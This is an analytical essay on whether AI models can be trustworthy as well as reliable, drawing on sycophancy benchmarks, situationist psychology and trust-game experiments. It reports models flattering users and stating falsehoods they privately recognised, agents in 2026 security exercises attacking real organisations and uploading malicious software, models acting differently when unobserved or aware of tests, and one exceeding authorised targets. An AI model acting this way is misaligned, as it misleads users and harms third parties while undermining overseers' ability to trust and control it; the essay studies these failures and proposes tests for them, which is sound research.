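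The participants nevertheless preferred the endorsing model. They rated its replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it for similar questions. Many described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The experiments had no neutral model, so some of the difference between the groups may have arisen because disapproval made people more contrite. The experiments also measured intentions after a single session, which are only indirect evidence of lasting dependence.

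### Current models under pressure

The tests from 2023 now reveal little about the best models. *Narration-of-Thought*, a 2026 paper on ethical reasoning, reports that recent models score close to zero on them, though a small sample from ELEPHANT still showed sycophancy. Anthropic's own figures, reported in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), are also low. The company scored its models for unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Over roughly 4,000 automated investigations per model, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77.

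Models do much worse when the user keeps arguing. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a user who is confidently mistaken, never concedes and brings a new argument every turn, for up to 25 turns. Half of the 200 opening questions rested on a false fact and half on a stereotype. The tested model "collapsed" when it stated the false fact or the stereotype as a general truth in its own voice. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the model had collapsed.

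| Model | False fact, by turn 5 | False fact, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

For each model, the false-fact figures include two to eight conversations in which it didn't know the right answer to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own, although a human annotator agreed with 88% of its verdicts in a sample. Few real users would argue the same point 24 times, so the results after five turns are probably closer to everyday use. Even those results are much worse than the scores on the older tests would suggest.

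Small changes in wording can also have a large effect. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared objections that named a rival answer with objections that only said the model was wrong. Naming an answer made small open-weight models 14 to 50 percentage points more likely to adopt it. A sycophancy rate therefore describes how a model responds to a particular kind of pressure, and rates from different tests are hard to compare.

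### When approval and reliance conflict

Whether a model is trustworthy depends partly on what it responds to in the person relying on it, and on whether its response helps with what that person is counting on. A sycophantic model adjusts to signs of pride or irritation that a more even-handed assistant might ignore. If responding to the person were enough, the flattering version of GPT-4o might have been more trustworthy than the earlier version OpenAI restored.

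Jones's fear test is whether a person would still do what someone is counting on them to do if there were no prospect of punishment. The same test can be run with approval in place of punishment, but removing the prospect of approval might change nothing, even in a thorough sycophant. A frightened person expects to be punished, whereas a model may not expect to be rated, and usually nobody rates its replies. Training may simply have left it with a tendency to write what used to score well. A more informative test would make what pleases the user conflict with what they are counting on.

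Suppose a user has spent three weeks on the budget for a research grant. They tell the model that they are proud of it, that it is due by midnight, and that they are counting on the model to catch any errors. The funder rejects budgets that don't match the project plan. The plan includes a research assistant for 24 months at £3,000 a month, or £72,000 in total, but the budget allows only £36,000.

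If the model points out the missing year, it has done what the user was relying on it to do. But the user asked for errors and will probably be grateful, so a model that only tracked approval might do the same. Now suppose the user adds sharply that their supervisor has already approved the salaries and they don't want to hear any more about them. Pointing out the error is now unwelcome, but the user still needs to know about it before midnight. A model that follows approval will only praise the layout and correct a spelling mistake, while a model that responds to the user's reliance will acknowledge the supervisor's approval and then say that the budget pays the assistant for only half of the project.

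A more far-sighted sycophant would also mention the error, because the user will be angry tomorrow if the funder rejects the application over it. But suppose this funder never gives reasons for a rejection. The user still relies on the model just as much, but will never connect the rejection with its advice, so mentioning the error can only reduce their approval of the model. Rewarding long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI planned to do, should therefore reduce sycophancy wherever users eventually find out how good the advice was. It would do less for this applicant, or for someone who never learns that a friendship ended because they didn't apologise.

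Nobody seems to have run this exact comparison, but some results are relevant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages in which users made claims with varying degrees of support. The models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when users seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% when users seemed open to it. Someone who resists correction needs it at least as much as someone who welcomes it, so the difference looks like a response to what would please the user. These figures are averages across models, whose overall rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%.

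Adding a short profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by another 7 points on average. The increase was almost the same for claims of high and medium consequence. A model that gave weight to what users stood to lose might have shown a smaller increase when the consequences were greater. But this is only weak evidence about reliance, because a claim can be important without anyone acting on the model's reply.

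Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Tang and colleagues found that in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed, this reasoning still contained the correct position. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro replied that the sensors detect metal, but agreed with the user on the twelfth turn. Its reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply contained no correction.

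Ignorance can't explain a reply like that, although a model's written reasoning may omit much of what produced the reply. Other models seem to go wrong earlier, while reasoning. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) describes tests of five models that reason about images, in which pressure from the user often distorted the reasoning as well as the answer. On one set of pathology images, this happened in up to 95.7% of cases. A person who had talked themselves into agreeing would seem less dishonest than one who knowingly said something false, but either would let down someone who was relying on them for a correct answer.

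### Whether good opinion could be enough

Pettit might object that approval and reliance are compatible, since wanting to be well thought of can lead people to do what others rely on them to do. An accountant who checks clients' budgets carefully in order to impress them is not being sycophantic.

This works for the accountant because clients and colleagues usually find out whether the budget was right. The desire for good opinion is a useful motive when the people who give it can judge the work. Users who ask a model to find errors often can't judge its work, because if they could, they would have found the errors themselves. Pettit's mechanism depends on people losing your good opinion when they let you down, but in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels, participants thought better of the model that gave them worse advice.

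Developers who chose their raters well could use approval to make a model much more reliable. OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update when ordinary users did not, and some groups of raters favour correction over flattery. But a model that cared only about approval would still have no reason to mention the missing salary if nobody would ever learn of it, while one that tried to deserve approval, in Jones's sense, would have a reason.

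### Users who count on comfort

Some people who show a model their work rely on it for comfort. Someone who shares a eulogy an hour before the funeral probably needs encouragement more than advice on revising it. Warm praise would then respond to their reliance, and detailed criticism would let them down. Bhattacharjee and colleagues allow for this by counting agreement as a fault only when the situation calls for something else.

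Some sycophancy may therefore be a mistake about what the user needs. A model might treat the proud grant applicant like the person with the eulogy. It would still be untrustworthy on Jones's account, which requires a fair idea of what someone is relying on you for, but it would have misunderstood the user's needs rather than given too little weight to their reliance. The results on openness also fit this explanation, because a user who seems closed to disagreement can look like someone who wants support.

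Misreading what users need probably explains some cases, especially when the request is vague, but it is a poor explanation when the user has asked the model to point out errors and given a deadline. If misreading were the whole problem, models should improve greatly when users say plainly what they need. The forum posters asked outright whether they were in the wrong, and the models still sided with them too often. In ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues also tried to reduce sycophancy by changing the instructions and by further training, but found some forms hard to remove.

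A model can also usually comfort a user without agreeing with them. It can tell the applicant that their three weeks of work shows in the budget and that one line needs fixing before midnight. A model that can reassure the applicant only by leaving out the error is responding to how they feel now rather than to what they are relying on it for.

### Warmth without the disposition behind it

People use warmth to judge whom they can rely on. In *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, Masotti describes two strangers who offer to help when your car breaks down on an empty road. One smiles and sounds concerned, while the other speaks in a flat voice with no expression. Most of us would sooner trust the first, because compassion usually comes with a wish to help, just as visible guilt after a failure usually comes with an intention to do better. A chatbot can easily produce the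 words of compassion or guilt, so users may trust it on what would be good evidence about a person. Masotti calls this the Emotions-Trustworthiness Gap.

Masotti also argues that current AI systems can no more respond to reliance than a calculator can, but the gap doesn't depend on this comparison. It exists whenever a system can sound caring whether or not it is disposed to do what people rely on it to do.

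Warmth may even be a sign that a model is less trustworthy. In a 2026 study in *Nature*, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Endorsement may be more misleading than a friendly tone, however. Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference between warm, human-like replies and neutral, machine-like ones in how far they changed participants' views of their own conduct. Endorsing that conduct had a larger effect, and it raised participants' trust in the model's integrity by 6% to 9%. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

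Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that people trust chatbots largely because they are fluent, quick, attentive and easy to use, none of which shows that they are trustworthy. They suggest seeing a chatbot as a skilled salesperson whose employer sets the goals. That comparison is too harsh for an assistant whose developer wants it to correct users. But Gulati and Oliver also expect users to trust a chatbot less when it is open about its limits and likely errors, which is a problem for honest assistants. An assistant that tells the grant applicant it couldn't check the overhead costs without seeing the funder's rules may seem less capable than one that says the budget is ready to submit.

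## Whether good conduct holds from one situation to another

An assistant might tell one grant applicant about the missing £36,000 but not tell another who phrased the request differently or made it after hours of other work. The first applicant would then have been lucky to be told. On McGeer and Pettit's account, a model is disposed to respond to reliance only if it would still respond when irrelevant details were changed.

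### The situationist debate

Long before language models existed, psychologists asked whether people who behave well in one situation also behave well in others. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. Children who were honest in one setting were often dishonest in another, so a child's behavior on one test poorly predicted their behavior on the next.

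In *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (1998), John Doris used later experiments of this kind to challenge Aristotle's idea that good character is firm and hard to change. In one of them, a woman dropped a folder of papers in front of people leaving a phone booth. Fourteen of the 16 people who had just found a dime in the coin slot stopped to help, compared with one of the 25 who had found nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes another experiment, in which people heard a crash and a woman's cries from the next room. They went to help 70% of the time when alone, but 7% when sitting with a stranger who did nothing.

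Doris's position, situationism, accepts that people have traits but holds that most are "local", meaning they show up reliably only in a narrow kind of situation. A review of Doris's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of Henry, who might be honest at work but not elsewhere. The reviewer complains that Doris never satisfactorily explains what counts as a situation. Maria Merritt, writing with Doris and Gilbert Harman, stressed how trivial the situational influences were. A compassionate person might reasonably walk past someone in need to reach a worse emergency, but not because a coin slot was empty.

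Critics have questioned the experiments. Other researchers had trouble repeating the result with the dime, and a study of 219 street-camera recordings of public aggression found that at least one bystander stepped in about 91% of the time. *Errors about errors* (2002) accepts the data but argues that the experiments did not adequately test anyone's character. Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* points out that far more than a few famous studies support the general finding that small features of a situation have surprisingly large effects on conduct.

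Pettit replies that the experiments show virtues to be less durable than we suppose, not absent. In a standard version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, 65% of participants followed an experimenter's orders to give a screaming man what they thought were lethal electric shocks. In another version, two experimenters gave contradictory orders, and participants stopped almost at once. This supports Pettit, because their concern for the man seems to have been there all along, but too weak to withstand a single insistent authority. The distinction makes little difference to the person harmed, but it matters for correcting the fault, since a weak disposition can be strengthened or protected from pressure.

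### Asking again in other words

A model can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that pose the same kind of problem with different names, order or details. The five best models got 96% to 98% of individual answers right, but on average they answered all four questions correctly on all four attempts in 86% of the groups.

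Some drop is inevitable when all 16 answers have to be right. A model that failed at random 3% of the time would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their errors were concentrated in particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions that it got right only on some tries.

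The stricter score matters to someone who hands over a batch of work and needs all of it to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91% on single answers and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98%, but on whole groups they scored 63% and 92%. When one of the twelve best models failed any question in a group, it usually failed only one and answered the other three versions of the problem correctly on every try. In those cases, the model's ability depends on details that should not matter.

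These figures probably overstate how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers were errors in reading images. People got 91% of the original questions right, but each person answered each question only once, so there is no human consistency score. The exam also measures only competence. A model that miscounts mugs has not disregarded anyone's reliance on it, although a user who needed the count is no better off than if it had.

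### Stated values and irrelevant details

Rewording questions has little effect on how people describe themselves. In *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025), people's scores on a standard personality questionnaire and a reworded version agreed closely, at 0.88 for agreeableness and 0.93 for openness, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Models do not always answer moral questions consistently. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) cites audits in which changing the order, wording or labels of the answer options altered models' results on moral and political tests. It also cites studies that found a gap between the values models state and the values their choices imply. Another study it cites found models fairly consistent across rewordings, except on controversial topics. A model's statement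 that it takes people's reliance seriously is therefore weak evidence that it does.

Shaw and colleagues also ran a version of the situationist experiments on models. Before a moral question, they inserted a short, unrelated text about something like a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. After unpleasant texts, the probability that a small Llama model would choose the better action fell by about 30 percentage points on average in clear-cut cases, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

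The parallel with the dime is weaker than the 30-point fall suggests, because that fall was measured against the question with no added text. Compared with neutral texts, such as one about getting ready for work, unpleasant texts lowered the figure by at most 9 points in any model. Most of the Llama model's fall came from having extra text in front of the question, whatever the text's mood. The effects were consistently smaller in GPT-4.1, the strongest model tested, and current models may also differ. One model's written reasoning also included what a person in a bad mood would be likely to do, so the model may have misunderstood the question and predicted someone's conduct instead of choosing its own.

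Giving a model a role also makes its consistency harder to judge, because the same verdict can rest on different reasons. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes answers from models trained to adopt an ethical outlook. One model, trained to judge actions by their consequences, agreed that people should perfect their character by developing virtues, and explained that virtues can lead to good outcomes. The scoring marked this answer as out of character because the statement expresses a rival outlook, but the model's reason fit the outlook it had been trained to adopt. For Jones, the reason matters as much as the verdict, so a test that compares only verdicts can overstate or understate a model's inconsistency.

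### Long tasks and conflicting goals

In the tests with argumentative users, models that defended a fact for five turns often gave it up by the twenty-fifth. An AI agent can also drift when nobody is arguing with it. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems. Each model was doing a security exercise to find secret information on a fictional company's system. It had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

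The people running the exercise were counting on Claude to stay within it, but the organisations it attacked were not relying on it at all, so the incidents are only an indirect test of how it responds to reliance. Anthropic's later experiments show in unusual detail how an agent's conduct can depend on what came just before.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Anthropic reran the model from points just before its harmful actions, adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in its text, in 55% when one step of its own work came after the reminder, and in 40% when three steps did. Without a reminder it never stopped. The reminder still applied three steps later, so the delay should not have mattered. These reruns began in the middle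 of a long attack, and a model may be easier to stop before it has started one. Still, users have reason to wonder whether something they mention at the start of a job, such as a colleague who needs the results, will still affect what the model does hours later.

Some of the models were also stuck on tasks they could not complete. An internal research model's target had shut down automatically partway through the task, and the model went looking for it and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. When Anthropic reran the model with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if something in its environment had failed, it gave up every time, within four steps of finding the target gone. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command to do so didn't work, and it eventually attacked an outside system too. Both cases fit Pettit's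 reading of the human experiments, because the models had some disposition to stop, but it gave way when the only alternative to continuing was to fail.

OpenAI has tested its models for the same fault. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards on the public version, went beyond the target it was authorised to attack in 48% of cases when a task was difficult or impossible, while GPT-6 Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, and says readers should consider the result alongside the company's findings about evaluation awareness.

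### Tests and simulations

Evaluation awareness means that a model shows signs of believing it is being tested. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that, according to Anthropic's system card, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when researchers were testing it. It told them that it would prefer everyone to be honest about what was happening. According to Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model was reasoning at length. OpenAI's system card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated.

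These findings do not show that the models behaved differently because they recognised a test. A model may recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere. But its good results might depend on that recognition, just as the shepherd in the story of the ring of Gyges behaved well only until he could make himself invisible. Models may also recognise a test without saying so, in which case the published rates of recognition are too low.

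The 2026 incidents suggest that a model can behave worse when it believes its surroundings are fake, because it may see no harm in damaging them. People usually expect the reverse, that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being observed. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated only about 1% of it as real. The model was able to recognise that the evidence was real, but something about the run kept it from doing so.

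In July Anthropic said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic now thinks it relied too heavily on what the model said about its own beliefs. When researchers added clearer evidence that a system was real, the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 said so rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead with the attack in roughly 45% of reruns, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet reliably kept it from uploading the software there, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. The model's claims about a simulation look more like an excuse for continuing than the reason it continued, although Anthropic found no evidence that it was deliberately lying.

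Observation had a smaller effect. At various points in the incident, Anthropic asked the model whether it might be causing real harm. An honest agent's answer would not depend on who was going to read it, but the model acknowledged that it might be in 13% of its answers normally and in 27% when told that the people running the exercise would not read them.

Anthropic later built simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. The simulations were also designed to provoke misconduct, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. In a real system, the newer models might have behaved well, or they might have mistaken it for a simulation. Anthropic's pre-release checks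 had not revealed behaviour as serious as that of Mythos 5, partly because they had never included an exercise that had signs of being both real and simulated and had no permitted solution.

### Which changes should matter

A trustworthy person treats people differently depending on the situation. They might criticise a eulogy a week before the funeral, but not an hour before. In a reply to the situationists, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rachana Kamtekar describes virtues as dispositions to respond appropriately to one's situation. Conduct that looks erratic to an observer may make sense given what the person is trying to do.

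This suggests a fairly simple rule for responding to reliance. A change in the situation should affect what a model does if it alters what someone is counting on, what they stand to lose or what would help them, or if it introduces something more important. A model that checks a dose more carefully for a parent than for a student is responding appropriately. Changes in the order of the options, an unrelated story about a smell, and three more steps of work since the last reminder alter none of these things, so it counts against a model if they change its conduct.

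It is harder to tell whether a new argument should change an adviser's recommendation than whether a new fact should. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) uses pairs of prompts about a manager deciding whether to dismiss a remorseful employee under a company policy. One prompt adds that leniency shows mercy, and the other adds that dismissal shows steadfastness. Neither adds a fact about the employee. A thoughtful adviser might find either argument persuasive, but one who always endorsed whichever argument they had just heard would help neither the manager nor the employee.

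The incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 shows both kinds of sensitivity. The model recognised that it had reached a real company's website, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because its name was almost the same as the fictional target's. In reruns, it acted against the site about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference. A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and most of what remained was harmless browsing. A firm note from the person in charge cut it to zero. The model was right to give weight to permission, but it hardly ever considered whether it had any. When researchers asked who had granted permission to attack a real company, it always conceded that nobody had.

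An agent can also properly take into account whether a situation is real. Nobody stores anything they need in a mock database, so deleting its records lets nobody down. But the agent has to be right that the situation isn't real, and it should check more carefully when a mistake would harm others more. A locksmith practising on a row of old doors should not drill into one that might belong to somebody's house, even if it is probably part of the practice set. Mythos 5 had far better evidence than the locksmith and never ran a systematic check.

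Observation is different, because whether anyone is watching does not change what a person is counting on. A model that helps someone only when it expects a reviewer to read the conversation fails Jones's fear test. But a model whose conduct changes with evaluation awareness does not necessarily have this fault, because a model that thinks it is in a test may conclude both that someone is watching and that nobody is really depending on it. The change is plainly objectionable only if it results from the first conclusion.

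### What has the disposition

It is less clear what we are judging when we ask whether a language model is trustworthy than when we ask about a friend. The same set of adjustable numbers can run thousands of conversations at once, most of which have no record of the others. The user depends on one of these conversations, and may be dealing with a character the model has learned to play, such as a patient assistant with a name.

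A single conversation is too brief and too dependent on chance to tell us much. The internal research model broke off its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop was mostly luck rather than the sign of conscience it might be in a person. A model's attitude can also change abruptly within one run. During a long run by Mythos 5, software twice condensed the record into a summary to save space. After the second time, the share of answers in which the model acknowledged possible real-world effects jumped from near zero to about 40%.

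The character seems a better candidate, since developers work hard to give it steady values. We might say that the assistant, as its developer describes it, would never ignore a user who was counting on it, but we could say the same of a doctor in a novel. The user needs to know whether the model will keep playing the character when the task becomes impossible or the instructions assign it another role. If it stops, the character's good qualities no longer help the user. An actor who plays a villain does not become untrustworthy, because the audience knows it is watching a play, but a user has no such warning when a helpful assistant becomes careless in the tenth hour of a task.

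This leaves the model, together with the instructions and tools it has been given. This combination stays the same from one conversation to the next, and a researcher can rerun it under altered conditions to see what it would have done. On this view, the gap between the 79% and the 1% is an inconsistency within a single system, much as a person may judge a quarrel unfairly while in the middle of it but fairly at another time.

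Product names do not reliably identify the system being trusted. OpenAI's update changed GPT-4o's conduct within days without changing its name. Kelly and colleagues mention that Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised accepting failure on impossible tasks. It released the other, which its staff found more usable, and now thinks leaving out that training was a mistake. A user's good experience with one version is only indirect evidence about its replacement.

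Even when we treat the model as the bearer, its traits can be local. Claude Opus 4.6 kept its word far more often in some games than in others, and another model may be careful in short code reviews and careless in long ones. Jones's definition allows this because it makes trustworthiness relative to a domain. But a local trait is useful only to people who can tell when it applies. Henry's employer can tell, because they know whether Henry is at work, but someone who leaves an AI agent working overnight cannot see how many steps it has taken since it last read their instructions, or whether it has begun to treat a real company as part of an exercise.

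## Tests that could tell trustworthiness from reliability

Suppose two AI agents each complete 95 jobs out of 100, one because training has made thoroughness a routine and the other because people are relying on it. Giving them more jobs would only confirm that their success rates are the same. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary whether anyone is relying on the job, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent's conduct changes. No published study of language models seems to have done this, but economists have run similar experiments on people, and much of their method would work for AI.

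### Changing only the reliance

In the example of the grant budget with the missing £36,000, an AI agent has to lay out the budget and report any errors. To find this one, it must compare the salaries with the project plan, which takes extra steps, but it has been told to use as few steps as possible. The researcher writes two versions of the job and mentions in both that a colleague has prepared a second budget, which the finance office has checked. In one version, the applicant will send the funder the agent's file. In the other, the applicant will send the colleague's file and keep the agent's for the records. The request, the error and the sum are the same in both, but missing the error will leave the applicant worse off only in the first.

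The *reliance effect* is the rate at which the agent acts when someone relies on it, minus the rate at which it acts when nobody does:

reliance effect = P(acts | someone relies on it) − P(acts | nobody relies on it)

If the agent reports the error in 85% of runs of the first version and 40% of runs of the second, the reliance effect is 45 percentage points. The effect would be negative for a model that gave worse help to people who had nobody else to ask.

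The two versions should be as alike as possible. If only one mentions a deadline, the agent may be responding to the deadline. The length of the text can also matter, since just adding text before a question changed a small model's answers in Shaw and colleagues' experiment. Both versions therefore mention the colleague's budget and differ only in which file the funder will read.

The effect could still come from something that usually accompanies reliance. People who depend on a piece of work are more likely to discover a mistake in it, and more likely to be grateful when someone else does. The researcher therefore also varies whether the applicant will learn of any errors and whether they would welcome a check. In half of the versions, an auditor will later send the applicant a list of any errors in the agent's file, and in the other half nobody will look at the file again. In half, the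 applicant says they love a thorough check, and in the other half they say they are sick of hearing about salaries. Combining these two factors with reliance gives a factorial design with eight versions, which lets the researcher measure the influence of each factor while the other two stay fixed.

### An invented example

The figures in this table are invented. They give the percentage of runs in which each of four idealised agents reports the missing salary. The first number in each pair is for an applicant who relies on the agent's file, the second is for one who does not, and the reliance effect follows in brackets.

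| Will the applicant find out? | Would they be pleased to hear? | Reliable tool | Sycophant | Penalty tracker | Reliance-responsive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 80 / 80 (0) | 90 / 90 (0) | 90 / 30 (60) | 90 / 40 (50) |
| Yes | No | 80 / 80 (0) | 20 / 20 (0) | 90 / 30 (60) | 85 / 30 (55) |
| No | Yes | 80 / 80 (0) | 90 / 90 (0) | 30 / 30 (0) | 90 / 40 (50) |
| No | No | 80 / 80 (0) | 20 / 20 (0) | 30 / 30 (0) | 80 / 30 (50) |

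The reliable tool does the same thing every time. The sycophant reports the error when the applicant would like to hear about it. The penalty tracker expects a complaint only from an applicant who has both lost the grant and learned why, so it takes care only when the applicant is relying on the file and will find out about the error. The reliance-responsive agent reports the error much more often when the applicant needs to know, and slightly less often when the news is unwelcome.

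Averaged over all eight versions, the tool reports the error 80% of the time and the responsive agent 61% of the time. Someone choosing by success rate would take the tool, and for many jobs that would be the right choice. The average reliance effect is more informative, but it can also mislead, since it is 30 points for the penalty tracker, which gives no weight to the applicant's reliance in itself. In the two rows where the applicant will never find out, only the responsive agent shows an effect. Those rows apply Jones's fear test, and the last one also removes the prospect of approval.

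An experiment could get this badly wrong by changing reliance, auditing and mood together. Suppose a researcher compared a cheerful applicant who relied on the file and would hear from the auditor with an irritated applicant who didn't rely on the file and wouldn't hear from the auditor. The apparent effect of reliance would be 60 points for the responsive agent, 60 for the penalty tracker and 70 for the sycophant.

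Real systems will be mixtures, and their effects may be much smaller. With 100 runs of each version, an effect of 50 points would have a standard error of about 6 points, so chance would be very unlikely to explain it. Detecting an effect of 5 points might take 800 runs of each version, which would bring the standard error down to 2.5 points. Repeating one story shows only how the agent handles that story, so the researcher also needs stories about many different jobs.

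Approval and reliance can also come from different people, because the person relying on the agent is not always the user. Someone might ask a model to translate the label on a neighbour's medicine. The neighbour will act on the translation but will never see the conversation or rate it.

### The ceiling problem

An agent that reports the error in every run of every version has a reliance effect of zero, just like the tool, but it may not be indifferent to reliance. Reliance may be a back-up motive, as it was for the person who loved looking after a friend's dog. A back-up motive makes no difference to what the agent does while it has enough other reasons to do the job.

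The test therefore needs a competing reason not to act, and the researcher should vary its strength. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the check takes 2 extra steps and the agent always makes it. When the check takes 20 steps, the agent makes it 95% of the time if the applicant is relying on the file and 60% of the time if not. At 200 steps the figures are 50% and 5%, and at 2,000 the agent never makes the check. The effect of reliance is then 0, 35, 45 and 0 percentage points. A researcher who tested only the shortest or the longest check would have missed it. The range of check lengths over which the effect persists is a rough measure of what McGeer and Pettit call durability.

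The version without reliance also shows whether the extra steps tempt the agent to skip the check. If the agent still makes the check for the records however many steps it takes, the extra steps don't tempt this agent. Trust games played with imaginary dollars have the same weakness, since the dollars may not tempt the agent either.

The competing reason must also be one that a trustworthy agent would resist. If the extra steps would use up time that a hospital needed, skipping the check might be right, because even a compelling reason can be outweighed. An instruction to be brief or the chance of a slightly higher score would be a fairer test.

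Looking for an agent that takes less care when nobody is relying on it may seem perverse, since someone who only wants budgets checked should prefer an agent that always checks them. An agent that always checks will show no effect of reliance, because it has no room to check more often. That result doesn't count against it, but it leaves open whose work the agent will skimp on when it cannot do everything.

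### How economists separated people's motives

In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Charness and Dufwenberg studied a trust game between two players, A and B. A could end the game at once, with $5 for each player, or rely on B. If A relied on B, B could keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that paid A $12 unless it came up 1. If A got nothing, A could not tell whether B had kept the $14 or rolled a 1. When the players could not communicate, 44% of Bs chose to roll, compared with 67% when B could first send A a message. The researchers also ran a version in which ending the game paid $7 each. Across the two versions with messages from B, 79% of the Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who made no promise.

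Charness and Dufwenberg proposed that people dislike letting others down, which they called guilt aversion. Rolling is worth $10 to A on average, because the die pays $12 five times in six. If B thinks A puts the probability of a roll at *τ*, then B expects that keeping the money will disappoint A by 10*τ* dollars. Let *γ* be the number of dollars B would give up to spare A each dollar of disappointment. B will roll if 14 − 10*γτ* is less than 10, or equivalently if *γτ* is more than 0.4. A player with a *γ* of 0.5 will therefore roll only if they think A puts the probability of a roll above 80%. On this theory, a promise works by making A more confident of a roll, which makes B more reluctant to disappoint A.

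This is close to a formula for reliance-responsiveness, because B's decision depends directly on what A is counting on. The results fit it. In the $5 version with messages from B, the Bs who rolled guessed on average that the As who relied on them expected 73% of Bs to roll, while the other Bs guessed 45%. But Bs may have based their guesses on what they already planned to do. They may also have rolled because they dislike breaking their word. The experiment could not separate that motive from a response to A's expectations, because making a promise also creates an expectation.

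*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a double-blind repeat of the experiment, meant to keep participants from worrying about what an outside observer might think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals, so concern about reputation with the experimenter probably does not explain the original results. This is the human equivalent of the lower half of the invented table.

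Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the effect of having made a promise from the effect of the recipient's expectations by switching partners. Pairs of students exchanged messages, usually promising to roll, before they knew which of them would make the decision. Vanberg then moved half of the recipients to a different decider. Deciders knew whether their recipient had been switched and could read the new recipient's earlier conversation, but recipients did not know whether they had moved. Deciders therefore knew that a recipient who had received a promise would expect much the same from either decider.

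| Decider who had promised to roll, now paired with | Decider's estimate of the recipient's confidence (0 to 1) | Chose to roll |
|---|---|---|
| the person they had promised | 0.80 | 73% |
| a stranger who had a promise from someone else | 0.76 | 54% |
| a stranger who had no promise | 0.62 | 52% |

If people mainly wanted to avoid disappointing others, they would have treated the first two recipients alike and the third worse. Instead, they treated the second and third recipients, both strangers, alike. Vanberg concluded that people have a preference for keeping their own word. This supports Hawley's emphasis on commitments more than an account based on what others expect.

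The result bears less directly on Jones's account, because Vanberg's recipients made no choice. They hoped for money but gave nothing up for it and planned nothing around it, so they expected something from the decider without relying on the decider. The result also depends on the setting. Other experimenters later switched partners in Charness and Dufwenberg's original game, where player A does give something up. In that game, people who had made a promise honoured a stranger's promise almost as often as their own.

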